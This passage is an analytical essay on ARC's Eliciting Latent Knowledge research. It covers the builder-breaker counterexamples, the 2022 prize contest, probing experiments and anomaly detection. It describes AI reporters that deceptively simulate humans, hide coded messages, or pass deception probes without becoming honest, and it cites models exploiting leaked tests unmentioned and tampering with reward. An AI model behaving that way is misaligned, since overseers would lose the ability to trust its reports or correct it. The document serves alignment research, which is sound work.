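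Judging each story separately doesn't remove the bias on its own. The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one version of an event, and the experts whose estimates added up to 164% each judged only one outcome, yet both groups were still biased. But comparing separate judgments can reveal the bias. Reviewers could copy the Istanbul design by giving one group only the failure and another the full story. If the second group gives the higher estimate, the detail has either inflated it or revealed a cause that the first group missed, and the two groups can discuss which.

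Independent raters help for a similar reason. Averaging their estimates can cancel out individual mistakes, but not an error that most of them share. Both Istanbul figures were already averages over dozens of people who estimated separately. Raters who have read different stories, or none, are therefore more useful than a larger group who have all read the same one.

A team can also imagine in advance that its project has failed and ask each member to explain why, an exercise often called a premortem. The fault-tree experiments are a good reason to try this, since even experienced mechanics didn't make up for branches missing from someone else's diagram. Team members should write their explanations before they see the breaker's, so that the breaker's list doesn't limit theirs. The exercise can find more ways to fail, but imagining a failure may also make it seem more likely, so people who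 didn't take part should estimate the probabilities.

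## Whether the counterexamples to eliciting latent knowledge were realistic

The counterexamples that defeated the ELK proposals depend on assumptions about how a future AI will work internally. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened its contest, it said that situations like these "may or may not come up in practice". A breaker only needs a failure that could happen, but anyone considering one of the rejected methods has to ask how closely the imagined AI resembles a real one.

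### The nine features

The contest's nine features describe a world in which the predictor and the person, even with help from AI assistants, reason with different Bayes nets. In rough order, from the easiest to accept to the hardest, the features are:

| Feature | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|
| The predictor foresees some tampering that looks innocent to people. | Very little, since skilled thieves already fool people. |
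| The predictor's net is far bigger than the person's. | The gap can't grow forever in a finite world. |
| A model can sometimes tell what a person will believe before it can tell what is true. | This may happen too rarely in training to matter. |
| After tampering, there may be no action that reveals it. | The fake must survive every check people could make. |
| Some undetectable tampering has nothing recognizable in common with detectable tampering. | Complicated attacks may reuse parts of simple ones. |
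| Translating the predictor's concepts into human ones can take a very long set of rules. | An AI trained on human data may share many human concepts. |
| Each human concept depends on a fixed share of the predictor's net, so translation gets slower as the net grows. | The AI may keep a summary of facts it often needs. |
| Simulating a person's reasoning is cheap, and no question a person thinks of makes it expensive. | A cleverly designed set of questions might, and ARC left this open. |
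| The predictor's huge net has a shorter description than the person's net. | Describing the starting state of the world may take a lot of information. |

The second and last features are compatible, because a huge net can follow short rules, as the Game of Life does.

All nine features are much less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, all nine would be true only about 4% of the time. The 70% is invented, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to ARC, because no single proposal's failure depends on all nine. For example, a penalty on the reporter's running time fails if translation is slow and simulating a person is fast. On the same assumptions, both would be true 49% of the time. Someone judging one method should therefore look only at the features its counterexample uses.

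### Bayes nets and real networks

Christiano and colleagues agree that no real AI will work purely by inference in a single Bayes net. They expect a mixture of rules of thumb, deduction and methods nobody has thought of, probably including something like Bayes-net inference. They found that similar counterexamples applied to every other simple test case they considered. They think it would be odd for a reporter to work on realistic predictors but fail on a Bayes-net predictor, since nothing about a Bayes net rules out honest answers.

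Christiano argues more generally in *My research methodology* that powerful models will probably take many steps that resemble logical deduction or updating on evidence. If a method fails on a model that takes only these simple steps, he doubts that it will work on a model that also does much else. A bigger and messier model is more likely to have at least one part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout. He had seen no alignment method that works because a model is complicated. A method might still work for simple reasoning and fail for complex reasoning, in which case he would start with simple reasoning and then move on to complex reasoning.

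Critics who work with real models object to the whole approach. They point out that early arguments about AI risk relied on analogies with evolution and on idealized machines, some with unlimited computing power. Neural networks, by contrast, have limited computing power, researchers can inspect and change their internals, and they often generalize better than theory predicts. Experiments can show that an assumption about these networks is wrong, but worst-case researchers decide in advance that a method must handle the test case however unlikely it is. The critics conclude that worst-case ELK lacks evidence from real systems and excludes such evidence by design.

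Christiano's argument is a good reply to anyone who hopes that messiness alone will keep a reporter honest, but a weaker reply to these critics, because training may give networks useful properties that a breaker's Bayes net lacks. A method that relies on those properties could fail the test case and still work on every network anyone builds.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes some entrants' proposals to let the reporter read only a small, fixed set of the predictor's activations, the numbers that a network's artificial neurons produce as it runs. The breaker's counterexample was a predictor that keeps a list of claims in its own internal language, where the position of each claim depends on what the predictor detected first. The reporter could not then learn about the diamond from any fixed set of activations. Such a predictor is possible, but experimenters can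 check whether existing networks store facts this way.

Experimenters need to know the right answers to score a method, so they mostly test it on questions people can already answer, while ELK is about questions people can't answer. Christiano and colleagues say that people who are optimistic about alignment in practice seem to believe either that honesty on easy questions will carry over to hard ones, or that weaker AIs that people can still supervise will help solve the problem before it becomes serious. A worst-case solution would not depend on either belief.

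### How foreign an AI's concepts might be

When the breaker assumes that honest translation is harder than simulating a person, the usual picture is a predictor that represents the world as atoms, while people think in terms of objects. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful but don't think it is very likely. They also admit that the translator couldn't grow forever, because the physical world has finite complexity.

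The predictor might instead use concepts at a higher level than human ones. It could forecast the distant future from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes or wants. But Christiano and colleagues worry most about a mismatch too messy to describe as higher or lower level. They point to large language models, in which people could recognize some structures and computations but could not recognize many others. In 2021 they thought these models might use mostly human concepts, but also that models might become harder to understand as they passed human ability.

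Christiano and colleagues spent most of their effort on identifying the right translation, but they couldn't say whether this subproblem was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. ELK also has to deal with predictors that learn their own goal-directed ways of reasoning.

Language models make one half of the breaker's assumption more believable. A model trained to predict human writing has already learned a lot about what people would say, so a reporter could easily simulate a person by reusing that knowledge. But honest translation may be easy too, if the model also keeps an accessible record of what is true. The breaker needs simulation to be much easier than honest translation, which doesn't follow from simulation being easy.

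### Counterexamples with extra assumptions

ARC was fairly open about which counterexamples were less plausible. Its contest judges distinguished objections that assumed little beyond the listed features from those that needed a further pessimistic assumption, and this distinction helped decide which entries won prizes.

The deliberately obfuscated human simulator belongs to the first group. Several entrants hoped to recognize a human simulator by how easily another model could adapt it to predict human behaviour. The breaker replied that a reporter could contain a scrambled version of the simulator, which gives the same answers but is useless for anything else. The Alignment Research Center noted that experts widely consider an extreme form of such scrambling, known in cryptography as indistinguishability obfuscation, to be possible. Simpler scrambling would defeat these proposals.

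A scrambled program usually takes more computation to run, but this isn't a problem for the breaker if the gap between the reporters is large enough. If honest translation took 1,000 times as much computation as simulating a person, a scrambled simulator could take 500 times as much as the original and still need only half as much as honest translation. That shows a suitable reporter could exist, but not that gradient descent would find it. The breaker's best argument that it would is that the training penalizes reporters that are easy to adapt, and so rewards any step towards scrambling.

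The compression counterexample is harder to believe. The builder compresses the predictor's internal state, keeping enough to answer questions but discarding what a reporter would need to reconstruct the video. The breaker proposes a compressor that estimates how probable a person would find each possible world and gives more probable worlds shorter codes. A world with probability 1/2 would get a code of about 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 would get about 10 bits. This code is extremely efficient, but it reproduces the person's mistakes.

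The simplest way to build the code is to list every possible world. With 100 independent yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers, or about 10³⁰. ARC said that the proposal did seem to make a bad reporter's job harder, and that it wasn't clear the counterexample was computationally feasible. Shortcuts exist in some settings, but supposing there is one here is a further pessimistic assumption. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

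ARC made a similar concession about a proposal that rewards a reporter for telling another AI something useful. A dishonest reporter could send the information through its choice of words, which ARC thought was almost always possible. If the builder removes that channel and requires the answers to be consistent, the reporter has to hide the information in details people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC called the reporter's ability to do this a substantive extra assumption, because there may be no efficient way to do it.

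Another disputed counterexample challenges a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later change is small. The builder trains a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The breaker supposes that the predictor at some point acquires a second, completely different way of predicting, which at first contributes very little to its forecasts. An honest reporter would immediately need a new set of translation rules, while a dishonest one could simulate a person for that part alone. The builder could answer that the predictor might learn to translate between its two methods, which would also help the reporter. ARC's breaker then has to assume that the predictor gains more by improving the new method than by learning that translation.

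### Looking for truth without labels

Experiments can test some of these assumptions. One early method for finding what a language model knows is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses no human labels, so it can't learn mistakes from them. The talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* explains that if a statement is true, its negation should be false, so researchers can search the model for a feature that follows this pattern.

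CCS gives the model a statement s⁺ and its negation s⁻ and records the activations for each. A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, then assigns them probabilities p(s⁺) and p(s⁻). As EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, describes it, training minimizes

[p(s⁺) − (1 − p(s⁻))]² + [min(p(s⁺), p(s⁻))]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe for assigning 50% to everything. The total loss is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, and 0.01 if they are 0.9 and 0.1.

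Many things other than truth can satisfy this formula. For example, a probe could report what a person would believe after watching the SmartVault's video. If the person would be certain that the diamond is safe, the probe assigns 1 to "the diamond is safe" and 0 to its negation, so its loss is zero even if the diamond is gone. CCS penalizes this probe where people would be unsure, but successful tampering leaves them confident and wrong. A probe could even track something irrelevant, such as whether the question mentions a robber, as long as it reversed its answer for the negation.

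CCS would find such a probe only if the network represents the irrelevant fact in a form the probe can read. It is hard to deny that some possible network does this, but showing that existing language models do requires an experiment.

### Models that know better than they answer

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to represent one answer internally and give another. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, on addition questions with "Bob" in the prompt, the model learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

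In their main test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tried them on Bob's hard ones. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is the same as what the model is about to output, so a probe could learn to track either. This is a small version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They then calculated

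share of gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor was the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling was the score of one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. On hard questions the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a probe that recovered 75% of the gap between them scored about 0.79.

| Probe | Training questions | Share of gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
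|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones, with labels | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones, with labels | 72% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All | 15% |

The best method recovered 89% of the gap when the test didn't require moving from easy to hard questions. On hard questions, it recovered 81% for addition, 49% for subtraction and 40% for a set of science questions.

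In these models, probes usually generalized in the honest direction. Honest translation also took very little computation, because the linear probes only multiplied each activation by a fixed weight and added up the results. The facts weren't scattered unpredictably either, since probes that read the middle layers often worked for both Alice and Bob. Probes that read later layers were less predictable, which fits the builder's earlier suspicion of reporters that depend on the end of the predictor's computation.

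The same experiment gives the breaker some support. Even probes with random weights sometimes scored well once the researchers had chosen which direction meant "true". Mallen and colleagues concluded from this that representations that track the truth and ones that track the model's output are both fairly common, so a dishonest reporter would also have had representations to read. The experiment also provides little evidence about foreign concepts, because the researchers had trained the models to give Alice's correct answers, in human terms.

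Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without eliciting the true ones. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far later outputs departed from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The method needs no examples of untruthful answers, so it could be useful for catching tampering nobody anticipated. But Bob's prompts also contain a different name, which may explain part of the result.

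A team at EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to improve on CCS by also requiring a probe to give paraphrases the same answer and optionally adding some labels. On the quirky models, averaged over all layers, the best versions scored 0.648, while simply comparing the average activations of true and false examples scored 0.63. The team called the empirical side of its project "largely unsuccessful". This is evidence that these particular consistency checks aren't a practical improvement, but it doesn't show that linear probes usually fail.

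Mallen and colleagues describe an experiment closer to camera tampering, in which Roger and colleagues (2023) trained models on several proxies for an outcome, much as the SmartVault's cameras are proxies for the diamond's safety. The experiment tested whether probes and fine-tuning could predict the outcome itself after training only on cases where the proxies were accurate. Mallen and colleagues consider this less like supervising a capable AI, because nobody trained the models to know the true outcome. This also makes failures harder to interpret, since a method may miss the tampering either because it failed to elicit the model's knowledge or because the model didn't know.

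### Models that keep secrets

More recently, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. An auditor, itself a language model, then tried to guess the secret using different elicitation methods. The paper also cites a report by Chen and colleagues (2025) of models that exploited leaked test cases in coding problems without mentioning it. Models that withhold relevant knowledge are therefore no longer hypothetical. But people can describe a secret word or a leaked test in ordinary words, so these cases don't show that models have concepts people lack.

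Training a model to keep a secret may also make the secret unusually easy to find. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids this by using Chinese models that their developers had already censored. To check their probing code, the researchers first reproduced an earlier deception probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.963 on a set of role-playing examples. It caught 86.7% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones.

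The usefulness of such a probe depends on how often models deceive. If 1 in 1,000 responses were deceptive and the error rates stayed the same, then out of 100,000 responses the probe would catch about 87 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 999 false alarms. Only about 8% of its alarms would be real.

The score also comes from a model that nobody had trained to evade the probe. The Alignment Research Center told contest entrants that breakers would often assume "you get what you train for", meaning that a model learns whatever minimizes its loss. If developers used the probe's output as a training signal, the model might learn to pass the probe without becoming honest, so a high score before that training is weak evidence of a high score afterwards.

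### What a success rate can't show

A run of good results can suggest that failures are rare, but it can't rule them out. Suppose all 96 quirky models had produced a perfectly honest probe. If 3% of such models would produce a dishonest one, 96 independent samples would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures. The 96 models came from only eight base models, so they were less informative than independent samples. The calculation also covers only models like the ones tested, while the breaker can choose a very different one.

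A single experiment can show that a failure is possible, but no number of successes can rule it out. ARC can therefore be right that ELK is unsolved in the worst case even if simple probes work on nearly every existing model. For someone choosing a method to use now, the experiments are still the better guide, at least for models similar to those tested.

Experiments are more direct evidence about whether a counterexample is possible when they show *why* a method works. If researchers found that training always leaves facts in a form that a simple probe can read, and understood why, a builder could rule out the predictor with the scattered list of claims, which a high success rate alone wouldn't justify.

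Christiano and colleagues hope that experimenters can use paper counterexamples to decide what to measure. One obvious candidate is the assumption that honest translation gets longer as predictors get bigger. The quirky models ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, so researchers could test whether honest probes have to become more complicated over that range. If they do, the breaker's assumption would start to look like an ordinary extrapolation from those results. If they don't, the builder would have some reason to expect simple probes to work on somewhat larger models, though not on models that have begun to use concepts people lack.

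## Whether any proposal has passed

As of late 2026, neither Christiano nor ARC has announced an alignment proposal for which they can't tell a failure story. They haven't announced that ELK is impossible either. Some proposals attracted years of work and others won cash prizes, but breakers found a failure story for all the main ones.

### Iterated amplification and imitative generalization

Christiano's first long-running candidate was iterated amplification, though he doubts he was ever unable to tell a failure story about it. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he guessed that he was most optimistic while writing a post about ALBA, an early version of the idea. By the time he finished the post, he basically had a story about how ALBA could fail.

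He kept working on amplification because he thought he could repair it. At first he hoped that an AI's learning could take place inside the amplification process. But learning from a large dataset produces intermediate results that the final conclusion depends on, such as summary statistics for each half of the data. A model may be able neither to memorize all these results nor to recompute them when somebody asks a question, in which case the assistants can't explain why the conclusion is true.

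Christiano based a failure story on this problem in his post "Inaccessible information". In the story, an AI searches through a huge number of possible models of the physical world and finds one that predicts what a computer outside the camera's view is doing. If its developers refuse to rely on this model, they fall behind competitors who do. If they use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers outside the camera's view hack the cameras, and the assistants cannot warn anyone.

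According to the post, Christiano had not become more pessimistic about amplification, but he proposed a new method a month later. When Wei Dai asked him why, Christiano replied that the post mostly clarified hard cases he had described about a year and a half earlier. Outsiders therefore couldn't have told from his publications when amplification had failed by his own standard. A colleague at OpenAI had worried less about these cases, partly because he only wanted a method that was good enough in practice.

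Christiano considered the new method, imitative generalization, a significant simplification of the algorithms he had been thinking about, but he didn't expect it to be the last one. He broke its simplest version himself, and later in 2021 he and colleagues broke it again using ontology mismatch. They kept it as one part of a larger plan, hoping to use it on predictors that learn their own goal-directed ways of reasoning.

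### What Christiano expected in 2021

During this period, Christiano forecast a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story. In the ELK report, he also gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case. He gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year, enough to change the team's picture of the problem. His co-authors had different views.

The team's optimism came partly from its work on penalties. At first, Christiano and colleagues thought the core problem was finding any loss function that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator. By the end of the report, several of their techniques seemed to do this in the simplest version of the problem. They were no longer sure that ELK had a fundamental difficulty, rather than many technical difficulties with particular methods.

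Nobody can score the 25–50% forecast yet, because it has no deadline. The forecast of major progress had a deadline of about the end of 2022. ARC invited the public to help within weeks of making that forecast.

### The 2022 contest

The prize contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held in January and February 2022 seems to be the largest public trial of the builder-breaker rule. ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for the best kind of new idea.

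The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the earliest entries separately. It evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, including $20,000 to Sam Marks, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC would also have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he was on its board.

ARC judged that the 32 winners had met the contest's entry bar, so it had to assume something new about the AI or the world to defeat them. Its summary of the results gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which cover about 90% of the submissions. That leaves roughly 20 entries with no published counterexample. If one of these had seemed to solve ELK, ARC would presumably have announced it, but outsiders can't check.

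Most entrants explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and ARC had underestimated how similar their ideas would be. This may mean that there are few natural approaches to ELK and that ARC had already found most of them. But the entrants were all responding to the same report, which may have led them to think alike.

### Reporters that are useful to another AI

ARC credits 16 people or teams with versions of the most popular idea, which builds on a simpler one. The simpler idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator gives the same answers about a real diamond and a perfect fake. The breaker replies with a reporter that treats the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. This reporter uses the numbers to choose a world that a person would consider possible after watching the video, then describes that world. Its answers vary a lot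 but are unrelated to what happened to the diamond.

The entrants instead proposed training a second AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, and rewarding the reporter when its answers helped. Random descriptions should be hard for a second AI with limited computing power to use.

The breaker's next reporter sends the second AI messages in code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten yes-or-no questions whose answers people can't check, and that the true answer to each is "yes" 10% of the time, independently of the others. Honest answers then carry

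10 × (−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9) ≈ 4.7 bits

of information, while ten answers used as an arbitrary code can carry 10 bits. A reward for useful information could therefore favour the code. Entries with no defence against such codes received only honorable mentions.

Better entries let a dishonest reporter send its message only through details that people can't check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. The builder can refuse to ask about irrelevant details like these, but the breaker can give a relevant example. If people can't rule out tampering, the reporter can answer "did anyone tamper with the camera?" either way without contradicting anything they know, so it could use the question the owner cares about most to send part of its message. ARC gave prizes to entries that forced the breaker to use a counterexample like this.

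### Continuous reporters

Sam Marks is the only entrant ARC names for the second idea. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, then steals the real diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth attempt, it takes about 0.002 seconds and goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator's answer changes suddenly, from "gone" in the first nine attempts to "safe" in the tenth.

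The builder can penalize this sudden change. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are two similar internal states of the predictor, and R is the reporter, the penalty might be

|R(*z*₁) − R(*z*₂)| / |*z*₁ − *z*₂|,

which is large when the answers change much more than the predictor's state does.

The breaker's counterexample is a predictor that stores what it knows as sentences. Adding "not" to "the diamond is in the vault" changes the sentence only slightly but makes it describe a very different world. The direct translator's answers must then change suddenly, and the human simulator may get the smaller penalty. The builder could train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, but ARC wasn't sure that such a representation always exists. Events in the world can also depend on tiny differences, such as a slight change in a ball's momentum that decides whether it rolls off a table.

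ARC hadn't found a definition of continuity that reliably favours the direct translator. It didn't argue that none exists, so a builder who finds one could still revive the proposal.

### Testing a reporter with hypothetical changes

Abram Demski, who later wrote *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, proposed using the reporter to make changes inside the predictor. The test runs as follows:

1. A person questions the reporter about a scene.
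2. The person, or a random process, picks a hypothetical change, such as "what if the diamond had been gone?"
3. The training program makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that leads the reporter to give the new answer.
4. The program recomputes everything in the predictor that depends on this change.
5. The person asks more questions and judges whether the answers are plausible.

If the reporter reads the predictor's own record of the diamond, then step 3 removes the diamond from that record and step 4 works out the consequences, such as an empty pedestal on camera. A human simulator instead bases its answers on the predicted video, so the smallest change might alter only the picture, and the other answers might not fit.

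The breaker replies with a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the predictor's computation for a signal. While this part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If the program alters it, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of the hypothetical change and answers as a person would if asked to imagine that change. Altering the signal can be a much smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's model of the world, so step 3 would select it, and the answers would pass every check in step 5.

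ARC didn't show that gradient descent would find this elaborate trick, but the training scheme would reward it, which is enough to defeat the proposal in the worst case.

ARC had shorter replies to several other common ideas:

| Proposal | ARC's reply |
|---|---|
| Train on more and more careful human judgments, and hope the reporter extrapolates to the truth. | It may imitate a judge who is more careful than any in training but still misses some tampering. |
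| Train in realistic simulations where the right answers are available. | Building enough of them is too hard, and honesty in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. |
| Randomly hide parts of the input. | A modified human simulator can make its best guess about the missing parts. |
| Train several reporters and select the ones that agree. | This helps only if some are already honest, and the human simulators may agree with each other more. |
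| Reward answers that help a person predict the video. | The human simulator has already used the whole video, so its answers may help more. |

### How the judging went

ARC wrote the rules, played the breaker and decided who won. It admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to applying slightly inconsistent standards in the first and second halves of the contest. It was sure it had made mistakes, but said it didn't have time to correct them. It also warned entrants that failing to win a prize wasn't a consistent sign that their ideas lacked value.

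One difficulty was deciding when two counterexamples are the same. In the ELK report, the breaker had already defeated a penalty on reading the late stages of the predictor's computation. Some entrants proposed penalizing the *number* of activations the reporter reads. Others proposed penalizing the reporter if another model could learn to reconstruct the video from those activations. The breaker could defeat all three proposals with much the same counterexample, because working out what a person will believe sometimes takes less information than working out what is true.

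ARC said that these counterexamples weren't technically the same but had "identical structure", so it was unclear whether such entries deserved a prize. An entrant should win nothing for a proposal that failed to handle a known counterexample, but at least $5,000 for one that forced the breaker to come up with a new one. ARC mostly avoided the question because most of these entries had other features that required a more complicated counterexample.

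The number of winners therefore depends partly on how ARC counted, but the main result is the same either way because the breaker had an answer under both counts. A more serious limitation is that a single team judged whether the counterexamples worked. Many builders tested ARC's confidence in its counterexamples, but the contest didn't test whether independent breakers would have reached the same verdicts.

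### ARC's change of direction

Later in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. The paper is about heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without proving it. People can check these arguments and revise them when they learn something new. ARC said the paper was on an open problem "currently central to our approach" to ELK.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November 2022, applied the new approach to the diamond example. The idea is to explain why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in ordinary scenes, where the diamond stays in the vault. If it forecasts one in a new scene for a different reason, a monitor raises an alarm. The owner then learns that the usual reason for seeing a diamond is missing, but doesn't get an answer in words.

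By 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had given up most of the approaches in its ELK report. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* calls them "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing", but still lists ELK among the problems that the newer work is meant to help solve.

Two years later, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, described even mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner". The researcher can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Mechanistic anomaly detection can't yet pass the builder-breaker rule, because Christiano's best outcome requires a precise algorithm.

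ARC now works mainly on estimating how a neural network will behave by analysing its weights instead of running it on many examples. The objection about scrambled human simulators still influences this work. If training could scramble a network's workings thoroughly enough, nobody could understand them by studying the finished network. The 2026 account therefore proposes watching the network during training and recording each new structure as it forms.

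None of this settles whether ELK can be solved. The posts listed on the Alignment Research Center's blog in November 2026 are mostly about estimation, and none announces a solution or an impossibility result. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano doesn't declare ELK solved or impossible either. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time and says that it can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. ARC may have dropped its earlier approaches only because heuristic arguments looked more promising.

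The change of direction makes Christiano's one-year forecast hard to score. ARC's picture of the problem had changed a great deal by the end of 2022, and a generous judge could count that as the major progress he gave a 25% chance. But Christiano and colleagues had hoped for marked progress towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why ELK is hard. ARC still couldn't state its new approach precisely four years later, so the approach seems to fall short of both.

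### Whether ARC found a hard case

The game can also end with a hard case that makes ELK seem impossible. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues didn't think anyone had found a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty.

The contest didn't produce one either. Its nine listed features looked like a possible hard case, but the winning entries dealt with them. The breaker then had to add assumptions, such as a predictor that stores sentences or an efficient way to hide messages. ARC hasn't described a single AI for which all these assumptions are true, and a builder could reasonably ask whether they are consistent.

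ARC later considered another kind of hard case. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses situations in which two different mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart. Its leading example comes from probabilistic primality tests, which check quickly whether a number is probably prime. In Fermat's test, a simple one, somebody picks a random number *a* and checks whether

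*a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*.

Every prime *n* passes the test for any *a* that it doesn't divide. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every *a* that shares no factor with it. So a number can pass because it is prime or by coincidence, just as a camera can show a diamond because the diamond is there or because someone has tampered with the camera. Better tests easily distinguish 561 from a prime, so a real hard case would need two mechanisms that no efficient test can tell apart.

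Even that wouldn't settle ELK, because the same post discusses four possible ways to solve the tampering problem without a general method for telling mechanisms apart. ARC grants that such an example might interest only theorists, and that it would leave open how to measure failures and design algorithms that fail gracefully. ARC still considers exotic counterexamples extremely valuable because it is looking for solutions that work in the worst case.

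By 2024, ARC was also concerned with whether every behaviour of a neural network has an explanation. A behaviour without one could be an obstacle to using heuristic arguments in the worst case, but it wouldn't show that ELK is impossible, because another method might not need one.

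## Whether failure stories can run out

Breakers have found a failure story for every main proposal so far, so nobody has yet had to decide what it would mean if they found none. A search that finds none would be some evidence that a proposal's failure stories have run out, unless there is always another story to find, in which case it would show only that the breakers stopped too soon.

### Why there might always be another story

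Nobody can list every possible world, so it may seem that a breaker could always find a new one in which the proposal fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes a similar problem with fitting curves to points on a graph. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. A builder who answers a counterexample may likewise address countless worlds and leave countless others unaddressed.

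An unlimited number of cases doesn't guarantee even one failure. For example, *n*² + *n* is even for all of the infinitely many whole numbers *n*, because it equals *n*(*n* + 1) and one of two consecutive numbers is always even. Assumptions can also make an infinite set manageable. If a curve has to be a straight line, two points determine it. The infinite number of possible worlds therefore shows only that breakers can't check them one at a time. A builder could still have an argument that covers all of them at once.

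A more practical worry is that repairs can create new failures. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski gives the example of an AI trained by rewards, which ordinarily gets feedback only on the situation it is in. Nothing it experiences can contradict the hypothesis that its goal is whatever number the reward circuit produces, so it can't learn that tampering with the circuit is bad. Everitt and colleagues proposed letting people judge hypothetical situations too, so that they could give a low value to one in which the AI tampers with its reward. The breaker can then object that if the judges are in a different situation from the AI's current one, the AI might try to manipulate them there.

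Whether this goes on forever depends on how many new failures each repair creates. Suppose a proposal starts with 10 failures, and each repair removes one but adds *r* new ones on average. If *r* is less than 1, the expected number of repairs is

10 / (1 − *r*),

which is 20 when *r* is 0.5 and 100 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected number is infinite.

Nobody has measured *r* for alignment proposals. In 2021, Christiano thought his own repairs were making progress. In *My research methodology*, he recalls that the project had seemed much harder ten years earlier, when he felt "kind of hopeless". He later believed that AI assistants could help people make judgments beyond their own abilities, and then that imitative generalization might overcome that idea's main remaining limitation. At each stage, he asked whether the remaining problem still felt as if it should obviously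 be solvable, and he didn't think this had led him into a dead end. This is only weak evidence that *r* is below 1, because he and his colleagues found a new failure story for imitative generalization later that year.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, has an argument from history that doesn't depend on infinity. Physicists moved from Aristotle's account of motion to Descartes's, then to Newton's and then to today's. The evidence available when each earlier theory was dominant also strongly supported the later ones, but nobody had thought of them yet. Stanford argues that this has happened repeatedly in virtually every scientific field. He concludes that today's theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of, which philosophers call the problem of unconceived alternatives.

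Stanford doesn't count rivals such as an all-powerful demon who makes a false theory look true, because a demon would cast equal doubt on every belief. He also grants that history is only fallible evidence. Even so, his argument suggests that a few breakers could easily miss a failure, just as generations of able scientists with strong incentives to find better theories missed ones that their own evidence supported.

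Another philosopher, Philip Kitcher, answers this kind of worry by challenging doubters to "give us a rival explanation", and scientists will then consider whether it is serious. This is reasonable in science, because scientists have to work with some theory and may as well use the best one available. It is less reassuring about AI, because an AI system can still fail in a way nobody has thought of.

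### Why the stories might run out

The number of failure stories matters less if each one is broad. Demski wants counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible, and he thinks the human simulator belongs to an especially important class of failures. He says a robust plan has to confidently establish that these failures won't occur. A builder who did that would answer a whole class of failure stories at once.

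Some counterexamples from the 2022 contest also worked against more than one proposal. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the scrambled human simulator also defeated two proposals to penalize reporters that are easy to convert to work with many predictors. A few families of counterexamples covered most of the entries, which had largely converged on approaches ARC already knew.

These results are encouraging, but they show that a few stories defeat many *proposals*. The stopping rule depends on how many stories can defeat *one* proposal, which is hard to tell because a round ends as soon as one counterexample succeeds. If every proposal fails at the same early obstacle, the same few stories will keep appearing, however many other failures the proposals would meet later.

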